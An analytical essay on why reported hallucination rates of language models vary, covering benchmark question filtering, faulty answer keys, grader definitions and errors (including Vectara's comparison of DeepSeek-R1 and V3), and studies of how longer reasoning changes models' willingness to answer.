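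An updated o3 might recall a little more, since OpenAI retests the latest versions of live models. But GPT-4o and o4-mini also improved, by 6 and 4 points in accuracy, and a shared cause such as a corrected answer key, a more lenient grader or a different prompt could have raised all three scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also says that the company's evaluations are "subject to some variation".

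o1's SimpleQA result did not change between December and April, although its PersonQA accuracy fell by 8 points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, from February, includes the same SimpleQA figures, 47% and 44%. Perhaps updates to o1 affected only its answers about people. Or OpenAI may have rerun PersonQA for the o3 card and reused the old SimpleQA result, in which case the card compares o1 in December with o3 in April on SimpleQA.

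The 7-point rise on SimpleQA is therefore statistically significant but not much larger than the changes OpenAI sees when it retests the same model. The 17-point rise on PersonQA is stronger evidence of a real increase. o1's hallucination rate moved by only 4 points between system cards, and o3's rate is still 13 points above the higher o1 figure.

Some drift in scores comes from changes to the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5. The August 15 version got 46% of SimpleQA right and 49% wrong, and the October 3 version got 44% right and 52% wrong. If the versions weren't labeled by date, this 3-point increase in the hallucination rate would look like another unexplained discrepancy.

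### A fourfold drop on ChatGPT conversations

The largest apparent improvement may also come from a changed test. In the GPT-5 card's test on typical ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect. Marina Lyubimova's summary of the later GPT-5.2 card, on the site Aigazine, lists rates of about 1.1% for the same model, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

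The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%, though it should have fallen if the model had simply become four times as reliable. In the original test, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response. At an error rate of 4.5% per claim, about 29% of its responses should have contained some error, but only 4.8% contained a major one, so most of its errors must have been minor. At a rate of 1.1%, a response with about 7 claims would have only a 7.3% chance of containing any error, so nearly every error would have to be major.

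A model update could hardly have caused that. More likely, OpenAI changed the conversations, the way it extracts claims or what it counts as an error, though Lyubimova's summary doesn't specify which. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI warns that its safety tests on user conversations have a similar problem, since they capture only one point in time while both the traffic and the evaluation process change. Part of the difference between o3's 12.7% and GPT-5.2's 0.8% may therefore come from changes in the test rather than improvements in the model.

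### Questions chosen because models fail them

Benchmark developers often remove easy questions, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. SimpleQA kept only questions that OpenAI's models answered incorrectly in at least one of four responses, and AA-Omniscience also excluded questions that were too easy.

This kind of filtering puts the models used to do it at a disadvantage. If two models each know an independent random half of the answers in a large pool, and a developer keeps only the questions that the first model misses, the first model scores zero and the second still scores about 50%. Closely related models, which share much of the first model's training data, will tend to be at a disadvantage too.

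On SimpleQA, the handicap should fall mainly on OpenAI's 2024 models and their relatives, especially non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o. That would make later reasoning models look better by comparison, so it cannot easily explain why they look worse. It is unclear whether the handicap affects o1 more than o3. PersonQA might have a similar bias, but OpenAI has not explained how it chose the questions.

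Selection also makes the score depend much more on the answering threshold than it would in ordinary use, and this effect matters more for o3. If each of the four responses is independently right 95% of the time, a question has only a 19% chance of staying in the test, compared with 94% if each is right half the time. The filter therefore removes most of the questions that models answer reliably and keeps those on which they must either guess or decline to answer.

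Suppose 10 of every 100 everyday questions are hard. One model abstains on all 10, while another with the same knowledge answers them and gets 6 wrong. Their error rates differ by 6 points. On a test where 90 of every 100 questions are hard, the same two models would differ by 54 points. Both figures are accurate, but everyday users would see only the 6-point difference.

### Wrong and outdated answers

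A hallucination rate also includes correct answers that disagree with a faulty answer key. OpenAI found this when it tested deep research on PersonQA. Some facts in the test were out of date, so the model could be marked wrong for naming more of a celebrity's children than the key listed. OpenAI concluded that the published rate overstated how often the model hallucinates. The same problem could penalize any model whose training data is more recent than the key.

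SimpleQA has faults too. ChatGPT agent, which browses the web to complete tasks, scored 91.4% on it, below the 95.4% of o3 with browsing. OpenAI looked into the gap and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading rubric, including facts that Wikipedia may have wrong.

The browsing results also limit how many answers in the keys could be wrong or outdated. With web access, o3's answers matched the key on 96.6% of PersonQA questions. Unless its searches often led it to repeat the key's mistakes, at most about 3% of the key's answers were wrong or outdated. Even if o3 had given the true answer to all of those questions from memory and o1 had abstained on all of them, this would explain only about 3 of the 17 points. By the same reasoning, at most 5% of the answers in SimpleQA's key were faulty. That could explain much of the 7-point gap, but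 only if o3 knew the true answer nearly every time the key was wrong.

Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified to address SimpleQA's incorrect labels, repeated questions and uneven mix of topics. On both versions, o4-mini was wrong on 76% of the questions it attempted, while GPT-5 mini's error rate rose slightly, from 54% on the original to 57% on the new one. If label errors had inflated the original error rates much, the rates should have fallen on the new version, though its different mix of questions might hide a small improvement from the corrections.

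### New versions of a test

When a flawed test is replaced, new results can't be compared with older ones. Claude Fable 5.1's index on AA-Omniscience went from 43 to 46 when the benchmark changed to version 1.1, and a reader who overlooked the version number might think Anthropic had improved the model.

Rankings can be just as unreliable when the benchmark hasn't changed. In September, two settings of GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and 43 on the original test by Jackson and colleagues, and Fable 5.1 scored 43. With 6,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so there is little basis for ranking the three.

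Artificial Analysis gives its revised test a new version number, but PersonQA has no public one. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that the answers in future versions of PersonQA would need even more careful checking. New questions or an updated o1 could have caused o1's lower accuracy in April, but corrected answers alone could not have, because o1 also abstained more often. If OpenAI did change the questions, o3's 33% is comparable with o1's 16% from the same system card, but not with o1's launch figure.

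## What graders count as a hallucination

A hallucination rate depends on what the grader (the person or model that labels the responses) counts as a hallucination, even when the questions stay the same. PersonQA and SimpleQA grade answers against a key of facts about the world. Source-based tests check whether a supplied document supports each statement, so a true statement can count as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it.

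### False statements and unsupported statements

If a model summarizes a passage that reads "Marie Curie received her second Nobel Prize in 1912," a summary that repeats the date passes a source-based test but fails a factual one, because she received the prize in 1911. Correcting the date reverses both results. Calling her "Polish-born" is accurate but also fails the source-based test, because the passage does not mention Poland.

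A model can be good at staying faithful to a source but poor at getting facts right, or the reverse. The University of Hong Kong scores the two separately, with higher scores for fewer hallucinations. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 tied at 60 overall, but R1 scored 52 on facts and 68 on faithfulness, while Grok 3 scored 36 and 84.

People who summarize contracts or medical records have good reason to prefer the source-based rule, because they need to trace every statement to the document and a model that adds true details from memory may also add false ones. But a 14% rate on a test that uses this rule doesn't mean that 14% of the summaries contain something false.

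### DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has run a source-based leaderboard since 2023. In the original version, described in *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara asked each model to summarize each of 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, using only the text provided. The published rates cover the 831 documents that no model refused. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (consistent), and the whole summary counts as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5.

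In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared R1 with V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on. Vectara also graded the models' summaries with pairs of general-purpose language models, using a method from Google. The table shows the percentage of summaries that each grader counted as hallucinated.

| Grader | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 3.9 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
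| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

R1's summaries had a higher hallucination rate than V3's with all four graders, but the gap was 10.4 points with HHEM and only 1.1 to 1.4 with the three language-model graders. o1's rate was higher than GPT-4o's with HHEM but lower with the other three. Chance could explain HHEM's 0.9-point difference between o1 and GPT-4o, which is only about 1.3 standard errors on 831 documents, but not its gap between R1 and V3, which is more than seven.

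Vectara suggested that R1 produces many borderline summaries, since its median HHEM score was close to V3's (0.91 against 0.93) but its scores varied far more. If so, R1's measured hallucination rate would depend heavily on the 0.5 cutoff. However, the published statistics also fit a simpler pattern, in which 14.3% of R1's summaries scored about 0.26 and the rest about 0.92. That would give a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.23, close to the reported 0.82 and 0.23. In that case, most of the flagged summaries scored well below the cutoff, and moving it a little would not change the rate much.

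### Removing the benign additions

A follow-up, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, examined what R1 added to its source texts. Given an article that named the hosts of the program *Weekly Idol*, R1 added that it was a South Korean television show. Given a report about plants in "an elaborate grow house", it wrote that police had found cannabis. Vectara calls such additions benign, meaning that they are not in the source but are supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so a reader would accept or even welcome them. Benign additions are usually true, but not necessarily.

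Five human annotators then reviewed 50 pairs of summaries, each pair containing both models' summaries of the same article. Vectara picked the pairs at random from those in which HHEM had flagged one summary and passed the other.

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Benign | Not benign | Rate without benign cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 | 26% |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 | 24% |

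Benign additions made up 72% of R1's hallucinations and 37% of V3's. Without them, the gap between the two models shrinks from 27 summaries to one. On these articles, R1 was hardly more likely than V3 to add something a reader would object to.

The 26% and 24% do not represent rates across the whole leaderboard, because Vectara deliberately chose articles on which the models seemed to differ. If 13 in 46 of R1's flagged summaries across the leaderboard were not benign, excluding the benign ones would lower its rate from 14.3% to about 4%. V3's rate would be between zero and 3.9%, depending on how many of its flagged summaries were benign. The gap between the models would then shrink from 10.4 points to somewhere between almost nothing and about 4, so benign additions would account for at least 6 points of it. This rough estimate rests on a small sample, and Vectara warns that its selection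 method may have inflated R1's benign share.

The language-model graders found a smaller gap largely because they missed benign additions. Vectara tested one grader with the prompt from Google's method, and the grader's judgments matched the annotators' on only 17% of R1's summaries. When Vectara added an instruction to analyze each summary sentence by sentence, agreement rose to 78%, and the grader went from finding hallucinations in few of R1's summaries of these articles to finding them in most.

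Vectara presents HHEM's 88% agreement with annotators on R1's summaries as a reason to use its classifier. A grader that flagged all 50 summaries would have scored 92%, because the annotators found hallucinations in 46 of them. On V3's summaries, HHEM's 70% agreement is only a little better than the 62% a grader would get by flagging none.

Vectara also tested whether R1's reasoning was the cause. When it gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written for each article and asked V3 for the summary, the hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly below V3's usual 3.9%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%. The additions therefore seem to come from how R1 writes its final summary. R1's training could still be responsible, since it may have changed how R1 writes as well as how it reasons.

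News coverage failed to distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models* reported that R1 "makes up answers" significantly more often than comparable models, and that V3 beat it in accuracy by more than three times. The leaderboard doesn't measure how often a model makes up answers or how accurate it is.

### Newer models and harder articles

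By August 2025, DeepSeek had updated both models and the gap had gone. The leaderboard then included these pairs, all graded by HHEM on the original articles:

| Without reasoning, or with little | Rate (%) | Words per summary | With reasoning, or with more | Rate (%) | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 8.0 | 79 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0 | 68 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1 | 202 |
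| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 98 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9 | 84 | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4 | 96 |

R1's rate had roughly halved since January and V3's had doubled. The reasoning model had a clearly higher rate only in the Qwen pair, where its summaries were also three times as long. If each stretch of text had the same chance of containing an unsupported statement, the extra length alone would have raised Qwen's 3.0% to about 8.6%, a little under half the way to QwQ's 16.1%. Length did not cause the original gap between R1 and V3, because R1's summaries were shorter at the time (77 words against 88).

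o3 also looks worse than o1 here, with a rate of 6.8% against 2.4%, or about 37 more summaries out of 831. This deserves more attention than it has had. Both models summarized practically every article and wrote summaries of similar length (78 and 73 words), so neither a lower answering threshold nor longer answers can explain the rise. A habit of adding benign details could, as it did for much of R1's rate, but Vectara has not published human labels for o3's summaries. Until someone does, the result is a point in favor of a real change in o3's behavior, though not necessarily toward more falsehoods.

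Vectara later replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Some were as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and about half were highly complex. The new prompt forbids models to infer anything or use their internal knowledge, so a benign addition also breaks an explicit instruction.

Reasoning models did badly on this version. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, although gpt-oss-120b had done slightly better than it on the old articles (2.4% against 2.9%). Long, technical documents may expose a weakness in reasoning models that short news stories did not. But the announcement doesn't separate benign additions from other errors, so we can't tell whether the old explanation for R1 applies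 to all these models.

Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and recommends both at the end of the announcement. One of its own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, was near the top of the August leaderboard with a rate of 0.9%, according to Vectara's own classifier. On the other hand, the company published the human labels that undercut its first headline about R1. It has also acknowledged the limits of existing detectors, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which introduces a grader that works from examples labeled by people. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents that a search has found.)

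### How grader mistakes create a gap

So far the graders have differed over definitions. A grader can also apply its own definition wrongly. Let *e* be a model's true error rate, *m* the share of its errors that the grader misses, and *f* the share of its correct claims that the grader marks as wrong. The measured rate is

e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

Suppose two models both get 10% of their claims wrong, and the grader misses a fifth of each model's errors. The first model writes short, plain sentences, and the grader marks 2% of its correct claims as errors. The second hedges and qualifies its claims, which leads the grader to mark 10% of its correct claims as errors.

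- First model: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 9.8%
- Second model: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17.0%

The second model appears to hallucinate nearly twice as often, although the two are equally reliable, only because the grader's error rates differ between them. If *m* and *f* are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*), so the grader's errors make a real difference look smaller but cannot create one.

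Hedging can easily lead graders to treat long answers unequally. A grader that splits an answer into claims might turn "some historians date the town to 1820" into "the town dates to 1820" and then mark it false. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's prompt guards against a similar error by telling the fact-checking model that the previous step may have rewritten an admission of ignorance as a claim about the topic, such as "I'm not finding a second marriage" as "she did not remarry".

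Graders of short answers can disagree about which label to use. If the right year is 1964 and a model replies "possibly 1962, but I'm not certain", one grader may call this a wrong answer and another an abstention. If a model replied this way to 10 of every 100 questions, its overall error rate would be 10 percentage points higher with the first grader. Graders can also disagree about partly right answers. AA-Omniscience has a separate label for them, but on a test with only "right", "wrong" and "not attempted", the grader has to choose one of those three.

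### How well OpenAI checked its grader

For its test on typical ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. The people agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in the grader.

The grader and the people disagreed on 25% of the claims OpenAI checked, probably because the sample contained an unusual number of doubtful claims. Agreement on ordinary claims is probably higher. In the test itself, error rates ranged from 4.5% to 12.9% of claims. If the people flagged no more claims than the grader did, the two could disagree on a quarter of a typical sample only if the grader flagged at least 12.5% of the claims and the people flagged an almost entirely different set.

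The more serious gap in the validation is that OpenAI gives one agreement figure for all the models together. To rule out the kind of bias in the example above, it would need to show that the grader is about as accurate on o3's claims as on GPT-4o's. Without that, the test cannot rank those two models, because their error rates were almost equal. The drop from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking is much harder to attribute to grader error, because even a grader that made no mistakes on gpt-5-thinking would have to wrongly mark more than 8% of o3's correct claims as false to produce it.

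### Which rises a grader could have produced

Definitions and grader errors matter most where a model writes freely. They explain most of the original increase in hallucination rate from V3 to R1 on Vectara's leaderboard, and they leave no reliable evidence that o1's rate is slightly higher than GPT-4o's. They may also have contributed to the low precision of R1 and QwQ in the long-form tests by Chen and colleagues, whose checker also counts unsupported claims as errors.

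They explain much less of the 17-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 on biographies written without web access. OpenAI used o3 itself as the grader there, so any tendency to favor its own answers would have lowered its measured hallucination rate. With browsing, the same grader faulted only 5.7% of o3's claims. If it was no stricter with answers from memory, false alarms could account for at most about 5 of the 17 points.

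Short factual answers leave even less room for grader error. o3's error rate on PersonQA is low with web access, so the grader can't be rejecting many correct answers, just as the answer key can't have many faults. Wrongly rejected answers could explain only 2 or 3 points of the 17-point rise from o1 to o3. The grader could also have counted o1's wrong guesses as abstentions when o1 hedged. To produce the whole rise, 17 of o1's 37 abstentions per hundred questions would have to be wrong guesses, which seems very unlikely, though only the unpublished responses could rule it out.

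## Longer thinking in the same model

Varying only how long a single model thinks before it answers is a cleaner test than comparing o1 with o3. The questions, the grader and the weights, which store the model's knowledge, all stay the same. If the error rate changes, the cause cannot be lost facts or a changed test.

James Xu Zhao, Bryan Hooi and See-Kiong Ng ran this test on 14 reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (first posted September 2025, since revised). They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES, which requires combining facts to answer questions such as which Pink Floyd album came out the year Picasso died. No model could search the web. The standard prompt asked for an answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise for "I don't know". GPT-4o-mini graded the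 responses and disagreed with human labels on 2 of 300. The researchers' "hallucination ratio" is the overall error rate.

They lengthened the thinking in three ways, depending on what each model allows:

- OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high.
- Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a thinking budget, a rough number of tokens to use.
- For Qwen3 and several small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking.

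| Model | Method | Change in errors on SimpleQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Effort setting | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | Effort setting | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | Effort setting | +12 |
| GPT-5 | Effort setting | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking budget | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | Effort setting | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | "Wait" | more than −12 |

The other seven models, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no consistent trend across the three tests. Accuracy changed little for most of the 14 models. For example, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort and got almost the same share of questions right.

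In its published scores, GPT-5 got 41% of the SimpleQA questions right and 15% wrong at low effort. With longer thinking, its errors rose by 9 points while its F-score stayed at about 52%, which implies that its accuracy rose by only about 2 points. By this rough estimate, about one in five of the extra answers was right, compared with nearly three in four of its low-effort answers. The earlier estimate for o3's extra SimpleQA answers was similar, at 22%, so longer thinking could have contributed to the rise in errors from o1 to o3. However, OpenAI has not said how long either model thought on these tests.

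### What else the settings change

Changing a model's effort setting may change more than the length of its thinking. In gpt-oss, the effort levels also change the system prompt or template, according to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how thinking affects the way models interpret words such as "some" and "or". The study therefore bases its claims about the amount of thinking on experiments that vary only the number of thinking tokens.

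By that standard, the evidence from Zhao, Hooi and Ng is not clean. The four largest rises in errors came from effort settings, and adding "Wait" did not consistently raise errors in any of the five models tested with it. Developers may have trained their models to answer more readily at high effort, regardless of how long they think. But "Wait" may itself make a model more cautious by prompting it to reconsider, and those five models were all small.

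The rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash occurred because a larger token budget let the model finish thinking and give an answer, which was often wrong. With a budget of 256 tokens, it had often run out before finishing and then abstained.

### Where the new errors came from

The researchers compared each model's responses to the same question at two thinking levels. For four models whose errors had risen, they took the questions the model got wrong only with more thinking and checked whether it had declined them or answered them correctly with less. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the other 5% were on questions it had answered correctly. On FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, more than 85% of its new errors were on questions it had declined.

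Errors fell in the two models mainly because they abstained more often, not because they became much better at finding the answer. At high effort, 93.1% of the SimpleQA errors that disappeared for Grok-3 mini became abstentions, and only 6.9% became right answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became abstentions.

The 95% figure is less surprising for a model that knows few of the answers, because it has few right answers to lose. If gpt-oss-20b had answered 10 of every 100 questions correctly at low effort and declined 60, then 86% of new errors would come from declined questions even if the errors fell at random on those 70. The analysis also uses only one response per thinking level, so it can't show how often responses change by chance. It follows changes in only one direction for each model, so it also can't show how many old errors disappeared while new ones appeared.

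The totals are more secure evidence for the same point. If errors rise by 25 points and accuracy hardly changes, abstentions must fall by nearly 25 points. Whatever happened on individual questions, the net effect was that gpt-oss-20b replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers on about a quarter of the test. Because the weights and questions were fixed, this is very direct evidence that willingness to answer can raise a hallucination rate by itself.

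The effect of more computation seems to depend on whether it goes into one long train of thought or several independent ones. When Zhao, Hooi and Ng sampled up to 15 separate responses and took the most common one, errors fell for all five models they tried, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. As before, most of the errors that disappeared became abstentions.

### How a guess becomes an answer

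The reasoning traces suggest why the model answers more often. In one SimpleQA question, the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted its uncertainty and declined to answer.

At high effort, the model's reasoning went through several candidate years before suggesting "maybe in 2005". It then added support for that guess, including a line on his CV, a list on the AAAI website and a memory of having read the announcement, although the model had no access to any of these. By the end, the reasoning read "fairly sure", and the model answered 2005 instead of the correct year, 1993.

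One FRAMES question required naming the villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b used the wrong release year, picked the wrong earlier game and made up a villain for it. Late in the trace, it wrote the correct pair of years, 2012 and 2022, but rejected them and kept its answer.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng call this confirmation bias. They also report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's SimpleQA traces at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably came later in absolute terms, although they describe it as appearing earlier. The percentages show that at high effort the model spent a larger share of its thinking on an answer it had already proposed.

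Other researchers have measured the growth in confidence directly:

- *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning level and found that deeper reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers. From low to high effort, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.
- *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how confident experts were in statements from reports on climate change. Its overconfidence rose from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens.

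These results complicate the idea of an answering threshold, because a model will answer more questions if its threshold falls or if its confidence rises without good reason. With a lower threshold, the model answers when it is less confident, but its estimate of its own reliability is as good as before. Unjustified confidence makes that estimate worse, so a user who asks how sure the model is will get a misleading reply. Both changes produce the same rise in errors with no loss of facts. The gpt-oss-20b traces look like the second case, which is a real and harmful change in behavior.

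The traces are only suggestive evidence. Zhao, Hooi and Ng print two full examples of this pattern, both from one small model, and a written trace may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

### The prompt matters more than the thinking

The standard prompt made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 decline more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers removed the instruction to abstain for these two models. They also told Claude to use its whole thinking budget. Each model's results can still be compared across thinking levels, but the results for these two cannot be compared with those of the other models.

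GPT-5 mini declined so often with the standard prompt that it could have been wrong on at most 20% of the questions. With the replacement prompt, it was wrong on 40.6% of the SimpleQA questions even at low effort. One sentence therefore changed the error rate by at least 20 points, more than the roughly 15 points from raising the effort to high.

In an appendix, the researchers also dropped the instruction for other models. Qwen3-8B's error rate on SimpleQA rose from about 30% to over 90%, and the rates for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose above 70%. Longer thinking did not consistently lower any of these rates. Hallucination rates from two sources that worded the prompt differently are therefore barely comparable.

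Another appendix compares six models with thinking and with no or almost no thinking. The table shows percentages of all SimpleQA questions, first with thinking off and then at a short thinking setting.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 44.6 → 56.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 97.4 → 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 41.7 → 70.5 |
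| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 60.5 → 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 80.9 → 33.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 52.6 → 36.5 |

Turning thinking on reduced errors in four of the six models. The strongest case is GPT-5, which answered more questions and still made fewer errors. A change in willingness to answer cannot produce that result alone. GPT-5 mini's error rate fell and then rose as thinking increased, from 82% with almost no thinking to 41% at low effort, then to at least 15 points above that low with longer thinking. Whether thinking increases or reduces this model's hallucinations therefore depends on which amounts of thinking are compared.

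### Why more thinking cannot add facts

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also offer a theoretical reason why accuracy stops improving. Like Kalai and colleagues, they consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Let *A* be the right answer. The model learned something about *A* in training or it did not, and at test time everything it writes comes from its fixed weights. This gives a chain:

right answer → trained model → reasoning → final response

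Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that it cannot increase along such a chain:

I(A; final response) ≤ I(A; reasoning) ≤ I(A; trained model)

If there are *m* equally likely answers, another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

share of right answers ≤ [I(A; trained model) + log 2] / log m

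For a birthday that the model knows nothing about, *I* is zero and *m* is 365, so the model can be right at most 12% of the time. This limit is loose, since a blind guess is right only 0.3% of the time. But it still implies that a model that answers 80 of every 100 such questions will get at least 68 wrong, however long it thinks.

The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not predict that longer thinking will make a model answer more often. That part of their explanation rests on the experiments. The limit also does not apply when the model can look things up. On 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find information, when GPT-5 mini had a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its errors from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its errors by over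 10 points.

A bigger limitation is that the ceiling depends on what the weights contain, which may be far more than the model can recall without thinking. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without thinking. Across models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled without it.

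In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Even this raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% the model reached with its own reasoning. The extra computation therefore helps regardless of what the model writes, but only up to a point. On a broader measure that counted whether any of up to 100 attempts was right, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

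The content of the reasoning matters too. Recalling related facts, such as the first nine kings of Nepal, helped the model name the tenth, while inventing facts made a right answer less likely. When every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, the model answered correctly 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions account for part of this gap, since they produce more invented facts and more wrong answers, but some of the gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

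Both teams are from Google and share members, so their results are not fully independent. The results still explain why thinking can help a lot at first and then add little. Once a model has retrieved what it can, further thinking can only use what the model makes up.

### Results from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on the newest models, but several partial tests exist. The largest suggests that accuracy varies more with thinking length than Zhao, Hooi and Ng found. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis listed some models' accuracy at several settings on the 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience.

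| Model | Lower setting | Higher setting | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% (low) | 55.9% (high) | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.7% (medium) | 43.8% (extra high) | 6.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% (low) | 21.5% (high) | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% (low) | 40.7% (high) | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.2% (low) | 15.5% (high) | 1.4 |

With this many questions, a gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the extra right answers may be lucky guesses by a model that answers more often, but lucky guesses are unlikely to explain a gain of almost 9 points. The gains shrink at the highest thinking settings. Artificial Analysis reported scores of 56% for GPT-5.5 on high and 57% on extra high, and in September Jackson and colleagues reported 66% and 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 on its two highest settings.

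*PhantomBench* asked gpt-oss-20b, the model with the largest rise on SimpleQA, for the dates of invented terms. In the most direct contrary result, its hallucination rate fell from 55% at low effort to 31% at medium. But the test excludes responses that hit the token limit before reaching an answer, which happened often at medium effort. If the prompts behind those responses were the hardest, the exclusion explains part of the drop.

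Tests of other skills mostly show small effects:

- On *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' claims against a simulated grid world, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without thinking to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. On questions about causes, its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at maximum effort.
- In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric test, Gemini 2.5 Flash made a diagnosis despite insufficient information in 24.2% of such cases with no thinking, 18.9% with 128 tokens and 23.2% with 2,048.
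- *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of software bugs that did not exist. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt made a larger difference than any amount of extra thinking.

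## Reasoning training compared with the model before it

Adjusting a model's effort setting doesn't change its weights, so it can't show how reasoning training affected them. That requires comparing the same model before and after reasoning training.

Developers train reasoning models with two methods, often one after the other. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of long chains of thought. This is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and receives a reward when a checker confirms its final answer.

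### Why the usual reward favors guessing

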